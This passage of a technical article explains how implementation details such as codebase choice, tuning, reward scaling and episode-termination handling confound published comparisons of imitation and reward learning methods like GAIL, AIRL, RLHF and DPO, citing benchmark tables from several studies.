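# How implementation details confound published comparisons of reward learning methods

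## What is being compared, and what counts as a confounder?

Reward learning is machine learning that uses human data to infer what a system should optimize, instead of relying on a reward that a programmer writes by hand. The data are usually demonstrations of a task, or judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Reward learning is useful in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, because some rewards are hard to write. In chess, the program can simply get one point for a win. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg, where a simple formula over the robot's sensors will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. In its broad sense, the term also includes imitation methods, which learn how to act and may never produce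 a reward function.

Reward learning research advances largely through papers showing that a new method outperforms older ones on shared benchmark tasks. Whether those results support the new idea depends on what else differed between the programs that produced them.

### From human data to a score

Most of these experiments have the same parts. A policy, usually a neural network, acts in an environment such as a simulated two-legged robot. At each step, the policy receives the environment's state *s* and picks an action *a*. An episode runs until a time limit or until something ends it early, such as a fall. The learning algorithm turns the human data either into a reward function or directly into a policy. If it produces a reward function, a reinforcement learning optimizer then trains a policy to collect as much of that reward as possible. Finally, the researchers run the policy in the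 environment and add up the environment's own rewards, which the learner never received. This sum, called the ground-truth return, is the number reported in the results table.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, set up their experiment this way on nine control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a three-dimensional humanoid walk. They trained an expert policy on each task's true cost (a reward with the sign reversed) and recorded a few of its trajectories to stand in for human demonstrations. They gave the recordings, but not the cost, to four competing algorithms, then scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the expert got 1. Christiano and colleagues did something similar for preferences. In addition to paid contractors, they used an artificial labeller that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Most language-model tasks have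 no hidden reward, so researchers count how often a person or another model prefers one system's answers.

### The families of methods

Behavioural cloning (BC) is supervised learning of the expert's action in each state. It needs recorded state-action pairs but no access to the environment. Its known weakness is that small errors carry the policy into states the expert never visited, where it has no data and makes more errors.

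Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or close to it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, put the difference as one between learning how an expert acts and learning why. A common version looks for a reward *r* that gives the expert a high total and every other policy a low one:

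$$\max_{r}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r(s,a)]-\max_{\pi}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(s,a)]+H(\pi)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy and $H(\pi)$ is its entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. Finding the inner maximum requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, and many older algorithms do this for every candidate reward, which makes them slow.

Adversarial imitation learning avoids the inner loop by training a policy and a classifier against each other. The classifier, or discriminator, outputs $D(s,a)$, the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon used the opposite convention, so the formula below swaps $D$ and $1-D$ in theirs.) Their algorithm, GAIL, looks for a balance point of

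$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much randomness in the policy counts. In practice the program runs the current policy for a while, adjusts $D$ to separate the new data from the expert's, and takes one reinforcement learning step on the policy with $-\log(1-D(s,a))$ as the reward. Then it repeats. If the discriminator were perfect, the policy would be minimizing a standard distance (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) between its own distribution of state-action pairs and the expert's. AIRL, the other well-known algorithm of this kind, uses $\log D-\log(1-D)$ as the reward. Both formulas rise with $D$, but the first is always positive and the second can take either sign.

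Preference learning starts from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. To turn the answers into a reward they used the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, then

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{\exp R_1}{\exp R_1+\exp R_2}=\sigma(R_1-R_2)$$

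where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards predict an even split, and a lead of 1 predicts that people choose the better clip about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward network, called a reward model, until it gives the recorded answers as high a probability as possible.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to preferences and then optimizes a policy against it. Since about 2019 the policy has most often been a language model, with a prompt *x* in place of the state and a whole response *y* in place of the action. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still describes the basic pipeline in three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, fit a reward model to human comparisons, and optimize the first against the second. The last step maximizes

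$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model from the first step. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Without this penalty, the policy drifts towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. The usual optimizer in early RLHF was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy.

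Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the known solution of the objective above: the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

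$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

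Here $h(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which measures how much likelier the response is under the policy than under the reference policy.

DPO and RLHF with PPO have the same optimum in theory, but their implementations have little in common. DPO is a short supervised training loop, while RLHF with PPO is a reinforcement learning system with dozens of settings. An experiment that compares the two methods therefore compares their implementations as well as their derivations.

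### Implementation details and confounders

An implementation detail is a choice in the code that a paper does not present as its contribution and may not mention. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) lists nine such choices in the standard public code for PPO that the PPO paper barely describes or leaves out. For example, the code divides rewards by a running standard deviation, rescales the observations, initializes the networks in a particular way and sometimes lowers the learning rate during training. Engstrom and colleagues call these choices "code-level optimizations" and distinguish them from choices that are not meant to change how the algorithm behaves, such as the software library. Whether a choice counts as an implementation detail depends on the paper. A penalty on the discriminator's gradients was the main idea of one paper on generative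 networks, but in much of the later work on imitation learning it is a line in a settings file.

A confounder is a difference between two compared systems, other than the claimed idea, that could explain the difference in score. An implementation detail is a confounder when only one system has it and it affects the score. Some confounders lie outside the code: one method may have had more demonstrations, a larger tuning budget (more settings tried before reporting a score) or a luckier seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). These differences usually put the older method at a disadvantage, because the people running it are proposing a rival method and have little reason to improve it. *IMITATION* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) provides a tested library of seven reward learning and imitation algorithms, partly to avoid spurious positive results caused by weak baselines.

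The problem is easy to write down. Let $\mu(A,X)$ be the average score that idea A would reach in codebase X over very many runs. Suppose a paper compares its new idea A, written in code X, with an older idea B in its original code Y. The observed gap is then

$$\underbrace{\mu(A,Y)-\mu(B,Y)}_{\text{idea}}+\underbrace{\mu(B,X)-\mu(B,Y)}_{\text{code}}+\underbrace{\mu(A,X)-\mu(A,Y)-\mu(B,X)+\mu(B,Y)}_{\text{interaction}}+\text{chance}$$

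The interaction is the extra amount, positive or negative, by which the new code helps A more than it helps B. Everything except chance cancels down to $\mu(A,X)-\mu(B,Y)$, as it should. Here is an invented case with chance set to zero:

| | Code X | Code Y |
|---|---|---|
| Idea A (new) | 80 | 45 |
| Idea B (old) | 85 | 60 |

The paper reports a score of 80 for A in codebase X and 60 for B in codebase Y, a 20-point win for A. Yet A loses to B when both run in the same codebase, by 5 points in X and by 15 in Y. The 20-point difference is the sum of −15 for the idea, +25 for the code and +10 for the interaction. Readers can't discover this from the paper because it omits two of the four cells, A in Y and B in X. Running more seeds would shrink only the chance term, giving the same wrong conclusion with a tighter error bar.

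Engstrom and colleagues filled in all four cells for a real pair of algorithms in ordinary reinforcement learning: PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). On the simulated humanoid, with at least 80 trained agents behind each estimate, the average returns were:

| | With code-level optimizations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 806 | 674 |
| TRPO | 1,030 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between PPO with its optimizations and TRPO without them, and PPO scores 220 higher. PPO scores 224 lower than TRPO when both have the optimizations, and 88 higher when neither does. In the terms above, the idea contributes +88, the code +444 and the interaction −312.

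The humanoid task gave the most extreme result of the three. On the other two, a hopping robot and a two-legged walker, PPO with the optimizations scored higher than TRPO with them, though on the hopper the difference was within the error bars. Engstrom and colleagues also searched over combinations of the optimizations for TRPO and added one more that they had designed for it, while PPO ran with the standard set. Some of the 1,030 may therefore come from the extra search. That makes the exact size of the reversal doubtful, but it hardly weakens the conclusion that the choice of optimizations mattered at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

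### Why reward learning is more exposed

In ordinary reinforcement learning, PPO and TRPO optimize a fixed reward supplied by the environment. In adversarial imitation, two networks train at once, and each one's output is used to train the other. Christiano and colleagues also update their reward model while the policy is learning. They preferred optimizers that can handle a changing reward, and they had to readjust TRPO's incentive to explore, the only optimizer setting they changed from values known to work in ordinary reinforcement learning. A single implementation choice can affect both learners, and choices for one can depend on choices for the other.

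Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, built more than fifty such choices into one program and trained over 500,000 agents. They found that the ranking of methods for regularizing the discriminator changed with its learning rate. Giving both methods the same settings is therefore not always enough for a fair comparison, because the shared settings may suit one of them better. This risk is smaller in RLHF for language models, where developers commonly finish training the reward model before they optimize the policy, and in BC and DPO, which have only one learner.

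Tuning is awkward for a different reason. It usually means trying several settings and keeping those with the best score, but in reward learning the score is supposed to be unknown. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a driver whose performance depends on an unknown function of the distance between cars, so recordings of the driving do not determine how well any given policy would do. Benchmarks do have a true reward, and researchers can tune on it. Orsini and colleagues ranked their configurations by the environment's reward, which suits a study of what these algorithms can achieve but is not possible for someone who has only a real robot and demonstrations. Two papers may both state that they tuned their methods even though only one used the true reward to do so.

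The learned reward itself has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step raises the totals of two equal-length clips by the same amount, so the Bradley–Terry prediction does not change. For language models, Rafailov and colleagues showed that adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. On tasks where episodes vary in length, however, a per-step constant acts as a bonus or penalty for each extra step.

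Whether comparisons can reveal a reward's scale depends on how people make mistakes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out what unlimited data of each kind could reveal about a reward. If people compared trajectories without error, multiplying the reward by any positive number would leave all their answers the same, so the scale could not be recovered. Under the Bradley–Terry model it can be, because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two options are, but only if people err exactly as the model assumes.

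The assumption about how often labellers make errors also varies between implementations. Christiano and colleagues assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time. If people prefer one clip in 90% of comparisons, the plain formula puts the two clips 2.2 units of reward apart, while the version with random answers puts them 2.8 apart. The same human judgements therefore produce rewards on different scales, which matters wherever the reward is combined with a fixed quantity such as $\beta$. Christiano and colleagues dealt with the arbitrary zero point and scale by normalizing the learned rewards to zero mean and a constant standard deviation before passing them to the policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, all the methods being compared start from the same rewards, even if their code later transforms them, whereas in reward learning the zero point and scale depend on the codebase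 from the start.

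## How much do results change when the same algorithm is coded again?

Most reward learning methods, including GAIL, AIRL and RLHF, contain an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. If two implementations of PPO behave differently, the same method built on each will behave differently too, even if the discriminator or reward-model code is identical. This difference is simplest to measure in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is fixed.

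### One algorithm, several codebases

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, compared three public programs for TRPO: the original code, a version in the research library rllab and a version in the library OpenAI Baselines. They gave all three the same hyperparameters and trained each for two million steps with five seeds. The average returns on two simulated robots, with standard errors, were:

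| TRPO code | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 |
| rllab | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |

The OpenAI Baselines version of TRPO ranked first on one robot and last on the other, so no single implementation can be recommended. In the same experiments, PPO scored 2,201 ± 323 on HalfCheetah. A researcher who compared it with the Baselines version of TRPO would report a lead for PPO of about 2,000 points. With the original TRPO code, the lead would be 262 points, which is less than the standard error of the difference.

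Results can differ even when the settings match, because a setting can suit one program better than another. When Henderson and colleagues changed the activation function in the policy network from tanh to ReLU, the HalfCheetah return rose by about 1,100 in the original TRPO code and by 840 in OpenAI Baselines. In rllab it fell by 50, well within the noise.

Chance accounts for some of the variation. Henderson and colleagues also ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical code and settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and found that the groups' average learning curves differed significantly on a standard test (p = 0.0016). A moderate gap between two five-seed averages is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The gap between 1,939 and 205 is about six standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

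These experiments show that codebases differ, but not which lines of code are responsible. To find out, Engstrom and colleagues compared PPO and TRPO with and without the code-level optimizations. They also trained PPO with all 16 combinations of four of the optimizations, tuning the learning rate for each. Reward scaling, network initialization and a falling learning rate each had a large effect on the final return. Engstrom and colleagues then removed the clipping of policy updates, which is PPO's central idea, and searched for the best set of optimizations to use without it. This version scored 831 on the humanoid, against 806 for standard PPO. It did somewhat worse than standard PPO on the hopper and the walker, but its average return on each of the three robots was higher than that of PPO with clipping and no optimizations.

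### Five versions of PPO on 56 games

Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* whether libraries have converged since then. They first looked for studies that treated implementations as interchangeable. Among the papers accepted by two large machine learning conferences in 2023, they found 16 that replaced an algorithm's original code with another version or switched between versions within one study. They knew of seven more from elsewhere. The search covered only papers that had "reinforcement learning" in the title and cited at least two popular libraries, so the 23 papers are examples and don't show how common the practice is.

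The main experiment used five implementations of PPO: the original one in OpenAI Baselines, and those in four popular libraries that were still actively maintained (RLlib, Stable Baselines3, Tianshou and CleanRL). All five used the same hyperparameters, which were close to those in the original PPO paper. Each implementation was used to train five agents on each of 56 Atari video games, for a total of 1,400 agents. An agent's result was its average reward over the last 100 training episodes. For comparisons across games, this average was rescaled so that random play scores 0 and a professional human tester scores 1.

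To compare two implementations X and Y over all the games, they estimated the probability that a run of X beats a run of Y:

$$P(X>Y)=\frac{1}{56}\sum_{m=1}^{56}\frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}S(x_{m,i},\,y_{m,j})$$

Here $x_{m,i}$ is the score of X's run $i$ on game $m$, and $S$ is 1 if X's run scored higher, ½ if the runs tied and 0 otherwise. They computed a 95% interval for the estimate by repeatedly resampling the runs within each game. They counted X as better only if the interval's lower end was above 0.5 and its upper end was above 0.75.

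Half of the runs with Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI Baselines beat the human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of the runs with RLlib and Tianshou. Tianshou's developers later traced their library's poor results to a misleading code example in their own repository. The algorithm's code may therefore have been sound, but a researcher who followed the example to build a baseline would still have ended up with a weak one.

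Within the stronger group, no implementation was better than another by the overall measure. But that measure averages across games, so an implementation that beat another in every run on half the games and lost every run on the other half would score exactly 0.5. Hundal and colleagues therefore also ran a one-way analysis of variance on each game, which tests whether the differences between the three averages are larger than the scatter within each group of five runs would explain. The three implementations differed at the 5% level in nine games.

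Hundal and colleagues read the source code for causes and found three discrepancies. Two of them, in how the programs limit and average gradients, made no difference: the gaps remained after they switched the features off. The third was the maximum length of an episode. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL relied on a game interface that ends every episode after 108,000 frames, about half an hour of play. OpenAI Baselines relied on an older interface with a higher limit. The researchers set the limit in Baselines to 108,000 frames, trained it again and repeated the test:

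| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines, 108,000 frames | p after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 | 0.09 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 | 0.11 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 | 1.00 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 | < 0.001 |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 | 0.006 |
| Krull | 10,370 | 9,589 | 9,535 | 9,654 | 0.04 |
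| Robotank | 19.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 0.01 |
| Video Pinball | 37,963 | 55,678 | 48,812 | 72,581 | 0.03 |
| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 | 0.008 |

The first three games no longer differed. In Atlantis, the default limit had more than doubled the reported score. Hundal and colleagues attribute the effect to training, because agents played longer before a reset. A longer episode also gives a surviving agent more time to collect points, so part of the Atlantis gap may come from how the score was measured.

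Scores still differed in six games. Stable Baselines3 scored far below the other implementations in Gopher and well above them in Robotank and Zaxxon. The developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL then found two further discrepancies, in how time limits are handled and how value estimates are clipped, that could explain the remaining gaps. Hundal and colleagues do not report testing either.

The count of six may be too high or too low. With 56 tests at the 5% level, about three games would appear to differ by chance even if the implementations were identical. If the threshold is divided by the number of tests, a strict but standard correction, four of the original nine games still differ significantly, and only Chopper Command does after the change to the frame limit. But with only five runs per game, the test could easily have missed real differences in other games. The gap between the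 two groups of libraries, and the effect of the frame limit on Atlantis and Double Dunk, are large enough that neither problem casts doubt on them.

Hundal and colleagues also tested whether changing the codebase can alter a published conclusion. They used Islam, Henderson and colleagues (2017), *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, which gives advice on settings for two reinforcement learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. They repeated three of its DDPG experiments on HalfCheetah with the Stable Baselines3 version of the algorithm. A batch size of 128 was again the best of the three tested. But the largest network now only tied with a smaller one, and leaving the reward unscaled was no better than rescaling it. Hundal and colleagues describe these last two outcomes as flipped, but "lost" would be more exact, since in both cases a clear win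 became a tie and the order did not reverse.

### Three versions of GAIL and two of AIRL

Reward learning adds more code that can contain errors, and the best direct test of that code is *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020). It uses very small tasks, each meant to test one ability or expose one known fault. The researchers ran public implementations of several algorithms on these tasks, giving each implementation 15 seeds and 500,000 steps per task. They did no tuning and kept most settings at their defaults. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

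The three GAIL implementations came from an early version of the *imitation* library, Stable Baselines (the predecessor of Stable Baselines3), and the code Justin Fu released with the AIRL paper. All three performed differently on one pair of tasks. In both tasks, the agent can move back and forth between two states until the episode ends at step 10, or it can step into a third state that ends the episode at once. In one task every step earns +1, so the agent should keep the episode going as long as possible. In the other every step earns -1, so it should end the episode immediately.

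The GAIL policies from *imitation* and Stable Baselines matched the expert in the task where the right behavior was to keep the episode going, and scored worse than random in the task where it was to end the episode. Fu's version did the opposite. The demonstrations came from an optimal expert in both tasks, so a method that actually imitated the expert would have done well in both. Each implementation tended either to prolong or to end episodes regardless of the demonstrations, depending on the sign of its reward, and it succeeded when the task rewarded that tendency.

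Other tasks showed differences unrelated to early endings. In Parabola, a point moves sideways at constant speed for 20 steps, and the agent adjusts its height to follow a randomly drawn curve. AIRL from *imitation* came close to the expert, while AIRL from Fu's code, the reference implementation by the first author of the AIRL paper, scored worse than random. The original code is therefore not always the strongest version, though Fu's did better than *imitation*'s on a task about walking to a goal on a large grid.

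GAIL's results on Parabola also depended on the implementation. The versions from *imitation* and Fu did well, and the one from Stable Baselines did badly. A paper comparing GAIL and AIRL on this task could therefore have found either one better. GAIL wins easily when both use Fu's code, but AIRL wins easily when GAIL comes from Stable Baselines and AIRL from *imitation*. Either result would have held up over 15 seeds.

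Nobody tuned the programs, so these gaps reflect differences in default settings as well as in logic, and tuning might have closed some of them. Two of the four researchers, Adam Gleave and Sam Toyer, had also helped to write *imitation*, whose GAIL beat the Stable Baselines version on every task. They had reason to know its strengths, though they published the code for all the experiments. Tasks this small are designed to exaggerate faults, so they can show that an implementation has a fault but not how many points the fault would take off a walking robot's score.

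For preference learning, Freire and colleagues had only one codebase, an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method, so they tested modified versions of it. They suspected that its results varied so much between seeds because the policy settled too early and produced clips that were all alike, leaving the reward model little to learn from. In one variant, the policy took a random action 10% of the time while collecting clips for comparison. This variant scored about the same as the original or well above it on every task. Another variant gave the policy a bonus for behaviour that was rare among the clips. This helped where the agent had to find one long path to a reward, but hurt on Parabola and the large grid. Either change could be taken for an implementation detail in a paper about something else.

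### One benchmark, two winners

The obvious remedy is to write all the competing methods in one codebase and tune them equally. Kai Arulkumaran and Dan Ogawa Lillrank did this twice for imitation learning and got different results each time.

In the first version, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021), *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, the best method overall was generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL). GMMIL has no trained discriminator. Its reward comes from a fixed similarity function $k$:

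$$r(s,a)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}k\big((s,a),(s_i^*,a_i^*)\big)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}k\big((s,a),(s_j,a_j)\big)$$

The first term is the average similarity to the expert's $M$ state-action pairs, and the second is the average similarity to the policy's own $N$ pairs. GMMIL had the highest average score of the newer methods on all four simulated robots, though on HalfCheetah its lead over AIRL (226 against 24) was well within the spread between seeds. BC beat GMMIL on two of the four. GAIL scored 13 on Hopper, where the demonstrations averaged 1,078. The main recommendation was to consider non-adversarial methods.

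Two years later, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2023) presented the final version under the same title. GAIL now did consistently well. With five demonstrations it scored 5,439 on Ant and 11,239 on HalfCheetah, while GMMIL scored 575 and 300. Much had changed in between:

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning optimizer | PPO | Soft actor-critic (SAC) |
| Simulator | PyBullet | MuJoCo |
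| Demonstrations | From a partly trained agent, one step in 20 kept | From an expert, every step kept, in sets of 5, 10 or 25 episodes |
| End of an episode | No special treatment | A flag marks the absorbing state, an artificial state that follows the end |
| GAIL | AIRL's reward and one gradient penalty | Three possible rewards and several regularizers, chosen by tuning |
| Tuning | 20 trials, with settings chosen for each robot | 30 trials per set size, with one setting for all four robots |
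| Seeds | 5 | 10 |

Any of these changes could have helped GAIL or hurt GMMIL, and the two researchers did not vary them one at a time, so the cause is unknown. The optimizer is a likely cause for GMMIL. PPO learns only from what the current policy has just done, whereas SAC stores old experience and reuses it. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank had to adapt GMMIL and two other methods to SAC, and could not get any of the three to work despite considerable effort, although the PPO versions had worked in an early form of their code. GMMIL's 2023 scores therefore come from a failed conversion and are weak evidence of how a working version would compare with GAIL.

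GAIL's low scores in 2021 are open to a similar doubt. GAIL matched the expert on a version of Hopper in the *imitation* library's own benchmark, so a score of 13 suggests a problem with the set-up more than with the method. The 2023 results also did not refute the earlier advice, since PWIL, a non-adversarial method new to the comparison, came within about 10% of GAIL on Ant and HalfCheetah with ten demonstrations. The finding that held in both versions was that BC was competitive when it had enough data.

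### Checking new code against old

Researchers who rewrite an algorithm can check that the new program reproduces the old one's results. Gleave and colleagues state that they compared the algorithms in the *imitation* library with prior implementations, but their published table lists only the returns of the library's own programs on five simulated robots, next to those of an expert and a random policy. The table shows that most of the programs learn the tasks, but not that they match earlier code.

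A new implementation of AIRL scored −110 on Ant, compared with −356 for the random policy and 2,408 for the expert. The AIRL paper had reported good results on Ant, but it used a custom version of the robot. The low score could therefore come from the new code or from the harder task, and finding out which would require running the old code on the new task. That is laborious because by 2022 the code released with the GAIL and AIRL papers depended on outdated software and had not been updated for more than four years. The new library's automated tests cover 98% of its code, but they catch only what their writers thought to check, so a reasonable-looking choice that lowers returns will pass.

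Papers still compare rival methods using separately released code. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, compared a new IRL algorithm with four others on four simulated robots, using one demonstration and three seeds. They chose SAC as the common optimizer but ran the rival methods from each method's open-source implementation. They could not reproduce some published results for one rival method, IQ-Learn, and copied the numbers from its paper. They left out AIRL because it performed poorly despite extensive tuning.

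On HalfCheetah, the new algorithm scored 5,075 ± 250 and IQ-Learn 5,043, a gap far too small to attribute to either the method or the code. The lead over GAIL was much larger. On Ant, GAIL scored 1,108, about a fifth of the expert's return. GAIL came close to expert level on Ant in the 2023 *Pragmatic Look*, but with at least five demonstrations instead of one. Either the shortage of data or the borrowed code may explain the low score. Running the new algorithm and GAIL in the same program would have separated these explanations.

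## How does the end of an episode decide which method wins?

Where episodes vary in length, the arbitrary zero point of a learned reward affects what the agent learns. Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps and each step counts γ times as much as the one before it, where γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. Adding a constant $c$ to every step's reward then adds

$$c+\gamma c+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}c=\frac{c\,(1-\gamma^{T})}{1-\gamma}$$

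to the return. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, every policy gains the same amount and the best policy stays the best. But in many environments the agent has some control over $T$, because a fall or a success ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, the constant adds about 10*c* to a 10-step episode, 63*c* to a 100-step episode and 100*c* to a 1,000-step episode. A positive constant therefore favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes, whatever the expert did. This push is episode-length bias. Papers on imitation also call it survival bias when it prolongs episodes and termination bias when it cuts them short.

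### Three rewards and an unstated zero

In adversarial imitation, the offset comes from the formula that turns the discriminator's output $D$ into a reward. Three formulas are common, and the third is the sum of the other two:

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D), used in GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Always positive |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Always negative |
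| log D − log(1−D), used in AIRL | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Either |

The signs matter because of how the code handles the end of an episode. A reinforcement learning program usually estimates the value of a step as its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. At the end of an episode there is no next state, so the program uses the reward alone. This is equivalent to sending the agent to an absorbing state, which leads only to itself, and giving it zero reward there forever.

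In ordinary reinforcement learning, zero reward after an episode ends is correct, because whoever wrote the reward function knew that rewards would stop there. In adversarial imitation, nobody chose that value. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that GAIL, AIRL and GMMIL all give absorbing states zero reward, often implicitly. Zero is worse than anything the agent could get by continuing if the reward is always positive, and better if it is always negative. Freire and colleagues designed their two early-ending tasks to expose this fault.

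AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but early in training it favors ending the episode. The discriminator can easily tell an untrained policy from an expert, so $D$ is low and most rewards are negative. This may be why GAIL did so badly on Hopper in the 2021 *Pragmatic Look*, where GAIL ran with AIRL's reward and no absorbing state.

### How going in circles can beat the expert

Kostrikov and colleagues worked through a small example with three states. The agent starts in state 1, where its only action leads to state 2. From state 2 it can go back to state 1 or on to the goal, which ends the episode. The expert goes straight to the goal in two steps. Another policy returns to state 1 once before going to the goal, so it takes four steps.

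The best possible discriminator between these two policies outputs the expert's share of each step divided by the sum of the two policies' shares:

| Step | Share of expert's steps | Share of looping policy's steps | D | −log(1−D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| 2 → goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.99 and nothing paid after the goal, the returns are

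$$R_{\text{expert}}=0.693+0.99\times1.099\approx1.78$$

$$R_{\text{loop}}=0.693+0+0.99^2\times0.693+0.99^3\times1.099\approx2.44$$

The looping policy wins, although the discriminator correctly gave the step backwards the lowest possible reward. (The paper prints the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477 because it uses base-10 logarithms. This shrinks every reward by the same factor, so the conclusion doesn't change.) With these rewards, the direct route wins only if γ is below about 0.73. Orsini and colleagues found that values of γ between 0.97 and 0.99 worked well on all their tasks.

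This calculation holds the discriminator fixed, but in training it would keep adapting to the policy. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, gave a version that doesn't depend on specific values of $D$. They assumed a reward of $R$ whenever the agent takes the expert's action and zero otherwise. An agent can then follow the expert until the last step and alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. This yields at least as much discounted reward as finishing when γ ≥ 1 − γ², or when γ is at least about 0.618. A policy that already matched the expert would face much the same incentive, since $D$ would be 1/2 on each of the expert's steps and each step would receive a reward of 0.693. Training could therefore push even a perfect imitator away from the goal.

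An always-negative reward has the opposite problem, because it can favor ending the episode early. Suppose an agent imitates perfectly for ten steps and earns log 0.5 each time. Its return is −6.6. If it instead takes one good step and then falls over in a way that the discriminator classifies as wrong, with $D$ = 0.05, its return is −3.7, which is higher even though the fall itself earned a very low reward.

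### A third of the expert's score without any demonstrations

Episode-length bias can also raise a benchmark score. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, whose episodes end when it falls. They replaced GAIL's discriminator with an untrained one that output 0.5 for every state and action. The reward was therefore 0.693 at every step, and training did not use the demonstrations. The agent still reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and beat behavioural cloning.

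Hopper gives one point for each step that the robot stays up, and its episodes stop after 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood still would score about 1,000. The constant reward contains no information about how to hop, but it encourages the agent not to fall, which raises its benchmark score.

The victory over BC is not very impressive, because Kostrikov and colleagues followed Ho and Ermon in keeping only one step in twenty from each demonstration to make the task harder. They note that BC is competitive with GAIL when it gets complete demonstrations. The comparison with the expert's return is more useful. A method with a positive reward can reach a third of that return on Hopper without imitating anybody, so only the part of its score above a third is evidence of imitation.

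### Learning a reward for the ending

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (DAC) remedies this by learning the absorbing state's reward instead of assuming that it is zero. The program adds one number to every observation, which is 0 in ordinary states and 1 in the absorbing state. All the other numbers are 0 in the absorbing state. When an episode reaches a terminal state, the program records a step into the absorbing state and then a step from the absorbing state to itself. It does this for both the demonstrations and the agent's own episodes.

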